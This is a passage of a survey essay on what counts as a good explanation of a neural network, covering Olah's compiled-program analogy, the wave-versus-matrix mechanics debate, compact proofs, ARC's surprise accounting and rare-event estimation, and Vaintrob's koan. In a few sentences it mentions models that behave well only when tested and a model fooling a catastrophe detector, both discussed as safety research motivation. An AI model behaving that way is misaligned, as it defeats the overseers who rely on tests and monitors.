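Olah's later argument, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), is more about meanings than images. Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, which a machine has translated into bare instructions without the programmer's names for things. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the contents of memory.

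Olah starts by pointing out that a network has too many possible inputs for anyone to learn what it does by trying them all. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with 237 digits. A programmer who takes apart an unknown program has the same problem, and solves it by reading the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do. But a line such as y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. It may set a deadline if x is a date, or add a delivery charge if x is a price. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, and a researcher can't interpret it without knowing what both represent. Olah concludes that researchers must divide a network's activations into pieces that they can understand independently.

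Superposition makes a model's mechanisms hard to picture. Olah and colleagues point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these meanings.

Olah expects explaining a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he thinks people who want a brief explanation will be disappointed. He accepts explanations without images, such as y = x + 5 with its variables named, so his argument is against formulas whose terms mean nothing to the reader. The argument also depends on the reader being a person, because a program that calculates a limit on a network's errors can use every weight correctly without any interpretation of the activations. Olah concedes that if a feature must be a property people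 can articulate, the definition leaves out any features that humans don't understand.

### Who has to understand

One argument for explanations that people can picture is about responsibility. The people responsible for a system must be able to judge the reasons for trusting it, and they can't judge reasons they don't understand. So the reasons must come in a form they can understand, even if a more accurate account exists in a form they can't.

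Sankaran retells a case that shows what may go wrong otherwise. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as higher risk about 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers examined which features it relied on, they found that it gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk of death. The records did show this, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers could edit the model to remove the association. A correct proof of the model's accuracy on those records would not have removed the danger.

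Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known recent case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that testing behaviour from outside isn't enough, because a deceptive model would behave well when questioned, much as a terrorist wouldn't admit to being one. He adds that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, so lenders can't use models that nobody can explain.

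Most of this supports looking inside models, whatever form the results take. A formula that reliably detected deception would satisfy Amodei's first concern even if nobody could picture how it worked. The mortgage example is different because an applicant or a court has to be able to understand the reasons for the decision.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the human-centred view further. They hold that explanations have value only if the people who deal with them can understand and act on them. Faithfulness to the model is necessary in most cases, but an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By its count, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, while only 11 per cent included a user study. In a separate survey of 34 researchers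 and practitioners, 15 named explaining results to end users as a challenge.

The human-centred position allows symbolic explanations, since Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that mainly aims to understand networks scientifically. Intelligibility also depends on the person, so an engineer may be able to act on a formula that is useless to a loan officer. The position therefore rules out explanations that nobody can use, but it doesn't imply that pictures suit everybody.

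The remaining argument is that people must understand something of how AI systems work if they want to remain in charge. If only machines have this knowledge, people can get it only by asking machines, and they will depend on answers they can't check. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such powerful systems work. Sankaran, more mildly, wants interpretability to enhance human reason instead of replacing it.

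People often depend on knowledge they don't have, for instance when they take medicine, but other people can check a pharmacist's work. The comparison is less reassuring when no person can check an explanation. Explanations that people can picture don't end the dependence by themselves, though. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and used an AI system to work out what they mean. At ten seconds per label, one person working full time would need about forty years to read the list. So although each label is easy to understand, people still have to trust the AI system for nearly all of them.

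### Waves and matrices

Physicists had a similar dispute a century ago. Lord Kelvin had said that the test of whether we understand something in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) describes how quantum theory undermined that test. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues developed matrix mechanics, which represents quantities such as an electron's position by infinite tables of numbers. Rules for multiplying the tables give the frequencies and brightness of the light that atoms emit, but the theory offers no picture of what the electron is doing.

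A year later Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, which uses a wave to describe the electron. This makes it easy to see why an atom can have some energies and not others. A string of length L with both ends fixed can vibrate only in patterns that fit a whole number n of half-waves into its length, so the wavelength must be 2L/n. Suppose an electron of mass m, confined to a narrow box of length L, behaves like that string. Its momentum is Planck's constant h divided by the wavelength, or nh/2L, and its energy is n²h²/8mL². The possible energies are therefore 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times the lowest one. The electron can't have an energy between these, because the string can't vibrate in a pattern with a fractional number of half-waves.

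Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics lacked Anschaulichkeit, a German word that covers both being visualisable and being intelligible. People can't help thinking in space and time, he wrote, and "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". In 1926 most physicists outside the circle around Copenhagen and Göttingen agreed with him that matrix mechanics didn't make atoms understandable. Experiments couldn't settle the matter, since Schrödinger showed that matrix mechanics was mathematically equivalent to his own wave mechanics. But nobody can picture even the wave for two electrons, because it exists in a space of six dimensions, three for each electron.

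In 1927 Heisenberg proposed a different meaning for the word *anschaulich*, one that does not require an image. Physicists understand a theory in this sense when they can predict qualitatively what experiments would show in all simple cases, and when they know that the theory never contradicts itself.

The philosopher Henk de Regt based his account of intelligibility on Heisenberg's definition in *Spacetime visualisation and the intelligibility of physical theories* (2001). He treats intelligibility as the value scientists place on whatever qualities of a theory help them use it, so it depends on their skills. In *Visualization as a tool for understanding* (2014), he concludes that visualisation is an effective tool for understanding but not necessary for it.

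Visualization has helped physicists even when the picture was false. De Regt's chapter *Visualizability and Intelligibility* describes the discovery of electron spin, which began in 1925 when George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit imagined the electron as a tiny rotating ball. The electron can't literally be such a ball, because its surface would have to move faster than light, but spin is a real property. The chapter's other main example is the Feynman diagram, which physicists adopted after the Second World War. It looks like a sketch of particles meeting and parting, but each line and junction stands for a factor in a formula, so a physicist can draw the diagrams first and then read off what to calculate.

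De Regt's conclusion counts against the view that an explanation of a neural network must be picturable. It supports accepting formulas as explanations, provided that researchers can think with them. Heisenberg's colleagues couldn't picture their matrices, but they could use them to reason about atoms. The history doesn't support accepting forty pages of machine-checked inequalities that no researcher can use, because on de Regt's account those pages aren't intelligible.

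### Choices that shape the picture

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects that any picture of a model's internals is already an interpretation, for two reasons. First, activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and people can see at most three, so researchers must project them into fewer dimensions to display them, which can make distant points overlap. Second, feature visualisation produces recognisable images only after researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking ones.

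Offert also doubts that there is always something recognisable to show. Some programs represent words as points in a space and solve puzzles such as "what is to woman what king is to man". The exact answer may be a point between all the words, so the program returns the nearest ones. Offert calls such a point a non-concept, because people can describe it only in terms of things it isn't.

Offert's main example is a network that Yahoo made to detect pornography. The programmer Gabriel Goh generated images ranging from those the network rated most pornographic to those it rated least. The least pornographic ones looked like hills and streams. No particular kind of image naturally represents "not pornographic", and Goh guessed that Yahoo had used landscapes as the negative examples in training. Offert objects that the model had learned a specific human notion of what is safe, although the documentation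 described only the definition of *unsafe* images as subjective.

The example also supports explanations that people can picture, because Goh learnt something about Yahoo's unreleased training data by looking at images. Researchers know which constraints they added and can change them. If a pattern appears under weak constraints as well as strong ones, it probably comes from the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves warn that constraints supplied by a second network produce the most realistic images but may make it unclear which network a detail came from. Several of the tests on curve neurons avoid this problem because they use artificial curves, incoming weights or hand-built copies, which involve no such constraint.

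Formulas involve choices too. Nanda and colleagues' formula for the adding network keeps five frequencies and drops the rest. But a formula makes it easy to measure what was left out, which an image usually doesn't, so Offert's objection is strong against a single image offered as proof. His remedy is to show many images, which is how the supposed dog's head turned out to be fur. Offert (2018), in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art*, still calls visual interpretability in that field "desirable, if not indispensable".

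### The pleasure of misunderstanding

A picture may also make people feel that they understand when they don't. *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who says that scientists often can't distinguish the pleasure of understanding from "the pleasure of misunderstanding". A correct explanation may also leave people unsatisfied. De Regt agrees that the feeling of understanding isn't evidence of anything, and Petri Ylikoski, another philosopher, thinks the feeling damages research.

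Some philosophers defend the feeling of understanding. Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote about simulatability) suggests that it can guide scientists towards better explanations. Stephen Grimm thinks it is reliable if the person's background beliefs are accurate. Grimm's defence is weak for neural networks, because nobody has much experience of how they work. Someone with accurate beliefs about clocks may still mistake the averaging network for one.

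It is better to test what people can do than to rely on their feeling of understanding. Michael Scriven wrote in 1962 that understanding can be tested as objectively as knowledge, and that examinations do test it. Researchers can test a picture meant to explain a neuron by showing it to people and asking which new images will activate the neuron. In experiments of this kind, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that feature visualisations helped, though natural images helped more.

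The argument from prediction answers the worry about feelings because it never relied on them. But it doesn't guarantee that the picture is right about the mechanism. Thompson notes that a person can fully understand an incorrect theory and use it with ease. Olah and colleagues propose a harder test, in which researchers use their explanation of a circuit to predict the effects of editing the weights.

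## The case for symbolic explanations that can be checked

People often want an explanation of a network for a practical purpose, such as guaranteeing that it rarely makes mistakes, estimating how often it will do something dangerous, or repairing a fault. The case for symbolic explanations starts from these purposes and holds that someone who wants a guarantee, for example, should judge an explanation by the guarantee it provides. A mental picture of the network may help a researcher find the explanation, but the explanation doesn't have to give anyone such a picture.

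The argument is stronger for large models. If a model's mechanism is too complicated for anyone to grasp, an explanation that a person can hold in mind must leave most of it out, whereas a computer can use all of a symbolic explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, takes this idea furthest. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. Such explanations can also be scored by how tight a guarantee they give, which lets a program search for better ones. Searching for explanations that give people a better feeling of understanding isn't possible in the same way, at least not without asking them.

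### From a mechanism to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a small network works to derive guarantees about its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had one attention layer and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

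The attention step takes a weighted average in which larger numbers get much more weight, and it raises each number's score roughly in proportion to that weight. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 20, 23, 7, 22, the number 23 gets about 76 per cent of the weight, 22 gets 22 per cent, 20 gets 2 per cent and 7 gets almost none, so 23 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

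To get a guarantee, they write a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove by ordinary mathematics that for every network M of this design

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular network then gives a minimum accuracy for that network. The full proof is the mathematical argument plus a record of the run. The record is by far the longer part, so they measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

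Two versions of C require no understanding. One returns zero for every network, which is a valid but useless guarantee. The other tries all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

Knowing the mechanism lets the researchers skip most of the inputs. Because attention is an average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would do alone. For the input 3, 8, 12, 10, the program checks inputs that end in 10, have 12 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 3 or 8. If the network is right on all of those, it must be right on the original. By checking only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assuming the worst about their order, the program guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. This proof takes about 34 million operations,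 which makes it roughly four million times shorter than the exhaustive one.

Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Small numbers get very little weight, so the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the most harmful of them is present. This takes about 2 million operations, and the average guarantee falls to 70 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how the program calculates the worst outcome. Suppose two parts of a network affect the right answer's lead. In one case the first part adds 10 and the second subtracts 10, and in another case it is the other way round, so the total is always zero. A program that takes each part's worst value separately gets −20, which never happens. If a researcher knows that the second part depends almost entirely on which case holds, they can move its average for each case into the calculation for the first part,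 and the program gets 0. Without this step, the 70 per cent guarantee drops to 35 per cent.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. Proofs that left fewer free parameters unexplained tended to be shorter, and shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees. They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee at the same length. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. This is nearly true of every network, and the guarantees were tighter for networks where it was closer to true. But the relationship is loose, accounting for only 41 per cent of the variance even for the strategy with the clearest trend.

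Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for grading any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. Its main appeal is that it is stricter than an ordinary test of a circuit, in which researchers replace the parts they haven't explained with zeros or typical values and see whether the network still works. A proof has to allow for the most harmful values those parts could take, so an explanation can't score well through a lucky choice of test.

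The method's strictness also makes it break down. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices together, and a very simple matrix approximates the product with only a small error. Approximating the four matrices separately would take less computation, but the program would have to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. Its limit on the total error would then be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee worthless. The problem gets worse in deeper networks. Errors of 1 per cent at each of 100 steps add up to 100 per cent in the worst case, but if their directions are random they mostly cancel and leave about 10 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. They also say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

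### Assuming there is no pattern

ARC funded that work and concluded from it that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which came out alongside the proofs, argues that this is because it is so hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, no one has proved that zeros make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, though almost everyone expects it. A proof about a network would similarly have to rule out unlucky coincidences among its parts.

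ARC therefore proposes assuming there is no pattern until someone points one out. A heuristic explanation is a formal estimate built on that assumption. For example, nobody has found a pattern in the digits of π, so the estimated share of zeros is one in ten, and that estimate would change if somebody found a pattern. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. When they explain a late curve neuron by an early one that feeds into it, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the effect. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did.

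Without certainty, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. It proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. An explanation's total is the number of bits needed to state it plus the surprise that remains given the explanation, and a lower total means a better explanation.

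ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs go into two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits to state it | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
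| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate returns TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that the last gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

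The NOT gates follow a pattern too. In the first layer, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other half lacks one, and in later layers the two halves match. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. This tendency weakens by half with each layer, but at the end it still raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of places where a NOT gate could be, so the total barely changes.

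The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this takes seven bits. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so with all the swaps in place, the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore always true, which completes the explanation.

The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random, negated it to get the bottom half and joined the two with an OR gate. The circuit had no other structure, so ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation than the 23-bit one. ARC applies the same rule to networks that memorise facts. If no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough.

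The sums depend on some judgement. Charging one bit for the OR gate assumes that AND was the only alternative, and someone with a longer list of possible gates would charge more. That hardly matters for a toy circuit, but for a large network reasonable people could arrive at quite different totals. (It is also interesting that the winning explanation here is one that people can follow easily, though nothing in the scoring rewards that.)

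### Doing better than running the model

Since 2025, ARC has mostly judged explanations by a more practical standard, whether they help a computer estimate a network's average behaviour better than running the network on random inputs would. ARC uses this standard because it is concerned about rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, testers need about a trillion random inputs to see it happen once.

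Knowing a model's internal structure can make the probability of a rare failure much easier to estimate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

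ARC conjectures that a suitable explanation always allows an algorithm to do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. With N random runs, the average squared error is the variance of the network's outputs divided by N. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, with which a suitable algorithm can achieve

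(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N

using about as much computation as N runs. As stated, an explanation could satisfy this by simply giving the true average. ARC closes the loophole by adding a randomly chosen question to the network's input and requiring good estimates on average over the questions. When there are many possible questions, a short explanation has no room to list the answers.

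The estimate must also be mechanistic, which means roughly that it never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose the explanation gives reason to expect an average of 0, but a hundred test runs all return 1. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. In a mechanistic estimate, the runs count as a hundred known exceptions among all the possible inputs, and the estimate stays near 0 until someone points out a reason for the 1s. ARC accepts this odd result because it is worried about models that behave well whenever people test them, and it is a mistake to assume that such a model will behave the same way on untested inputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the summary of a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

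The best results so far are for networks with random weights, which haven't learnt anything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study these in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For example, if a single neuron's input follows the standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from the outputs for a hundred random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06. For a whole network, the researchers' program describes each layer's activations by their averages, variances and correlations, and by further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's description from the previous one, without running any inputs through the network.

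In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method is particularly good at rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many runs would almost certainly miss such an event.

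It is debatable whether this explains anything. A full table of the three-way relationships among 256 neurons has nearly 17 million entries. The method also identifies no features or circuits, although a random network probably has none.

The results are much weaker for trained networks, which have structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 weights, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC roughly matched sampling for a network with 32 weights but failed for one with 432, although it had discovered what several of the neurons do. ARC regards that explanation as incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. *Miniature mathematical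 mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk by ARC's vice-president of research, calls this standard a practical intermediate target that can be surprisingly difficult to reach.

ARC has also made the problem for random networks a public contest. *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (AIcrowd, 2026) announces prizes of over $150,000 and networks with 32 layers, four times as many as in the warm-up. An entry can score well without explaining the networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than a reference sampler's. The entry uses a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, the same for every network, and a faster way of multiplying matrices. It would be odd to call that an explanation of the networks, since the contestant chose the inputs without looking at any of them.

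ARC seems to have expected this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it offers separate prizes, awarded at its discretion, for the method that most improves understanding, and says it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code. So even here, people have to decide what counts as understanding.

ARC's larger plan is to find explanations for powerful trained models. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon is less than even. He puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant at about 10 per cent. ARC also directs readers to a series of posts on the obstacles by a former member, David Matolcsi.

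One obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it appears. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator.

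Another difficulty is that the estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation it receives. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the explanation comes from a procedure that tracked the model's training and gives accurate estimates on average. But being able to check symbolic explanations was a large part of their appeal. Researchers can compare an estimate of common behaviour with test runs, but not an estimate of a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe, the case they care about most.

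### Finding a fault and proving it fixed

Software engineers rarely try to prove that a whole program works, but they can prove that one routine in a web browser uses memory safely, or that a patch removes a fault without causing others. Debuggability applies this standard to language models. On this view, an explanation should let people find the mechanism behind a fault, change it with predictable results and certify the change for a limited set of inputs.

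A model that writes code might sometimes end a piece of quoted text too early because it mistakes an apostrophe for a closing quotation mark. The set of inputs might be every snippet of up to ten symbols from a short list. To locate the fault, researchers pick out the part of the network that seems responsible and search the set for counterexamples, which are snippets where the mistake happens while that part is inactive, or where the part is active without causing the mistake. Then they change the part and check that the mistake disappears and the model's other outputs stay the same. To certify the repair, they have to prove both results for every snippet in the set.

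One way to get such proofs is to write a short program that is meant to do the same thing as the circuit. A solver, software that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for an input on which the two differ. It either finds one, which shows researchers where their explanation is wrong, or proves that none exists. Symbolic circuit distillation is an early attempt to automate the whole process, from extracting a program to proving that it matches the circuit on a limited set of inputs.

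Two neurons in ARC's 432-weight network make a good example. The network reads a sequence one number at a time. If p and q are the two neurons' activations and x is the next number, their new activations are approximately

p′ = p + q

q′ = x − p − q, or zero if that is negative.

The neurons p and q both start at zero. On the sequence 3, 1, 5, p takes the values 0, 3, 3 and q takes the values 3, 0, 2. Their sum is 3, then 3, then 5, which at each step is the largest number so far. The proof that this always happens has two cases. If x is greater than p + q, the new sum is (p + q) + (x − p − q), which is x. Otherwise q′ is zero and the sum stays the same. The two neurons therefore do the same as a program that starts at zero and keeps a running maximum.

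Solvers can handle neurons like these because each one creates only two cases, both with simple arithmetic. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, and standard attention uses exponentials, which are much harder for solvers. The real weights are only close to 1 and −1, so the program matches them approximately and someone has to bound the error. A proof about a circuit covers only that circuit, so a repair may fail even when the proof is correct if another part of the model can cause the same fault.

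### Short files and slow programs

A compressed copy of a network's weights is short, accurate and checkable, but it explains nothing. The compact-proof method rules it out because getting a guarantee from the file would require a computer to unpack it and run the network on every input, so the proof would be no shorter. Ruling it out is harder with surprise accounting, which counts bits. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random string has almost the highest complexity possible for its length, yet there is nothing in it to explain. ARC therefore draws on a related measure, sophistication, which counts the part of a description that specifies a pattern but not the part that records random detail.

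A harder case is AlphaZero, which learnt board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training code and a random seed completely determine the finished network, and they would fit in a small file. But a person who wants to know why the network chose a move learns nothing from that file without repeating the training. ARC's researcher guesses that a proper explanation may be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. This seems a good answer to the objection, though it means that what counts as an explanation depends partly on how much computation the user has available.

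### Symbols without names

Another objection, which extends Olah's point about unnamed variables, is that symbols are no clearer than weights unless something ties them to the world. Suppose a medical program contains the rule "if fever and cough, then test for influenza", and someone replaces the names so that it becomes "if G17 and G42, then G9". The program still reaches the same conclusions, so the English names only helped the reader and didn't affect the logic. Whether G17 is true when a patient has a fever depends on whatever sets G17, not on the rule.

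Some people conclude that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than logical ones. They think logical systems look clear because people wrote them and supplied the labels, and that a logical system that learnt its own symbols from data would be as obscure as a neural network. Defenders of logic can answer that even with unlabelled rules, one can trace which rules led to a conclusion and see what would follow if one of them changed. This helps when there are thirty rules, but with a billion it helps no more than tracing a billion multiplications, for the reason Lipton gave about very large decision trees.

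The objection shows that writing something in symbols doesn't by itself make it clear. It applies less to guarantees about outputs, which only require people to know what the inputs and outputs mean. In the largest-of-four task, everyone knows what these mean, and the proof is valid whatever people call the steps in between. The objection applies more strongly to guarantees about the inside of a model. If engineers prove that a circuit never activates the feature for harmful requests, their conclusion about harmful requests is no more reliable than their evidence that the feature represents them.

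### Equations with few terms

A sparse equation can still be hard to interpret, though researchers who look for formulas in data often prefer those with few terms. The equations for p and q have only five terms between them, and every coefficient is 1 or −1, yet hardly anyone would recognise a running maximum in them without thinking to add p and q.

A sparse equation can also be arbitrary. Suppose a researcher predicts height from the lengths of the left and right legs. A method that penalises extra terms will probably keep one length and drop the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. Both equations predict height well, but a reader who took either as a mechanism would conclude that only one leg mattered.

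Sparsity is still useful to people who want proofs, because fewer connections mean fewer cases to check. In the 432-weight network, ARC made progress with five neurons that have few strong connections and got stuck on the other eleven, most of which have many more. Sparsity also sometimes helps a reader find the right variables, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found them.

### Trusting a proof and understanding it

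The most serious objection is that a person still has to understand what a machine-checked proof proves. Mathematics has a precedent. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand special cases and had a computer check them. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand, and some worried about errors in the program.

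In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a proof assistant. Users of a proof assistant write their definitions and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean and other current systems work the same way. A reader who trusts the core program doesn't have to trust the mathematician, AI system or other software that produced the proof.

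The 2005 computer check gave mathematicians better reason to believe the four-colour theorem, but no new insight into why four colours are enough. They could do without that insight because they understood what the theorem says, which is simple enough for a child to follow. They also needed the formal definitions to be right. If the definition of a common border had been so narrow that no two regions ever shared one, the core program would have accepted a valid proof of a trivial statement.

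The precedent therefore supports proofs that nobody can follow, as long as people understand the claim and its definitions. That is easy for the network that picks the largest of four numbers, where the claim is that it answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. A claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe is much harder to write down. One plan ARC considers is to use other AI systems as a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. An estimate would then cover only how often the detector labels an output catastrophic, and ARC points out that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

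A proof assistant also can't check whether people have chosen the right statement to prove. Proving only how accurate the pneumonia model was on past records, for example, would have been the wrong choice.

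## The view that the standard depends on the purpose

Some researchers think no single standard exists, because whether an explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. Anyone explaining a network has to choose what to prove about it or how much of it to describe. Dmitry Vaintrob made a version of this point so often at one conference that a colleague named it Dmitry's koan, after the riddles of Zen Buddhism. According to *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025), people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

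### How precise is precise enough

An explanation can be very coarse and still score well. Take a language model that chooses among 65,536 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, it gives them all the same probability, so its loss (its average surprise at the next token) is log₂ 65,536, or 16 bits. Suppose training reduces the loss to 4 bits, and a table of which words tend to follow which others has a loss of 7 bits. The table then accounts for 9 of the 12 bits of improvement, or 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but Vaintrob says that such tables do account for most of a large model's improvement. Yet nobody would say the table explains three quarters of the model, since it can't answer a question or even keep to a subject.

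It would be just as silly to demand an explanation of every detail. Some details come from the training data, which contain blurred photographs and wrong labels and are only a sample of what people might have collected. Others come from the random weights with which training starts. Still others arise because a network can often only approximate the function it has learnt, as the adding network approximates an integral with a limited number of neurons.

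Vaintrob thinks it is too demanding even to require an explanation to cover everything that improves the model's predictions on new text. He imagines a line from a Jane Austen-inspired story about cat pirates, which fans have shared online a few dozen times. Some copies end up in the training data and others in the test data, so a circuit that has memorised the line improves the test score, but explaining that circuit is hardly as important as explaining one that deals with Paris.

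Vaintrob's solution, which he calls natural degradation, is to make the model worse on purpose and see what survives. Researchers choose a higher loss, say 4.5 bits, and randomly pick a network that has this loss and weights close to the original ones. They find it by combining small steps that reduce the loss with random nudges to the weights. The nudges damage every circuit, but the loss-reducing steps mostly repair the circuits that the loss depends on. The circuit for Paris survives because Paris comes up often, while the one for cat pirates soon disappears. If a claimed mechanism is still present in the degraded network, it is probably one of the more general ones.

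Copies of the model saved earlier in training also perform worse than the finished model, but they may lack parts that matter. For example, the adding network memorised its answers long before it learned a general method, so an early copy would contain those answers but not the method.

Researchers still have to decide how far to degrade the model. Vaintrob suggests that one natural scale is the gap between the model and a much better one. If the better model has a loss of 3.5 bits on the same text, the gap is half a bit, and adding it to the model's own loss gives the 4.5 bits above. The model already falls half a bit short of what is possible, so anything that disappears when its loss rises by another half bit is small compared with its existing errors. Vaintrob uses Claude 2 as an example of the weaker model and Claude 5, which didn't exist when he wrote, as the better one. He adds that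 an explanation of Claude 5 that performed as well as Claude 2 would be a massive triumph.

Vaintrob isn't certain that loss is the right measure, because further training for a particular use changes it unpredictably and some models could lower it just by scaling up their highest scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, crediting the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, therefore extend the koan by adding that people must choose the measure of precision as well as the level. For example, a simple rule might give the same answers as a medical model for 990 patients out of 1,000 but the wrong answers for the other ten, who are all the patients with a certain rare disease. An average precision of 99 per cent may be good enough for a manager planning how many beds the hospital needs, but not for a doctor who treats that disease.

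### Values and theories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the koan to illustrate a more general claim, that explanations depend on the interpreter's values. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation, and weaker evidence for it, than someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that interpretability researchers could, or should try to, follow the old ideal of keeping such aims out of scientific reasoning. They think the field is more like climate science and public health in this respect than theoretical physics.

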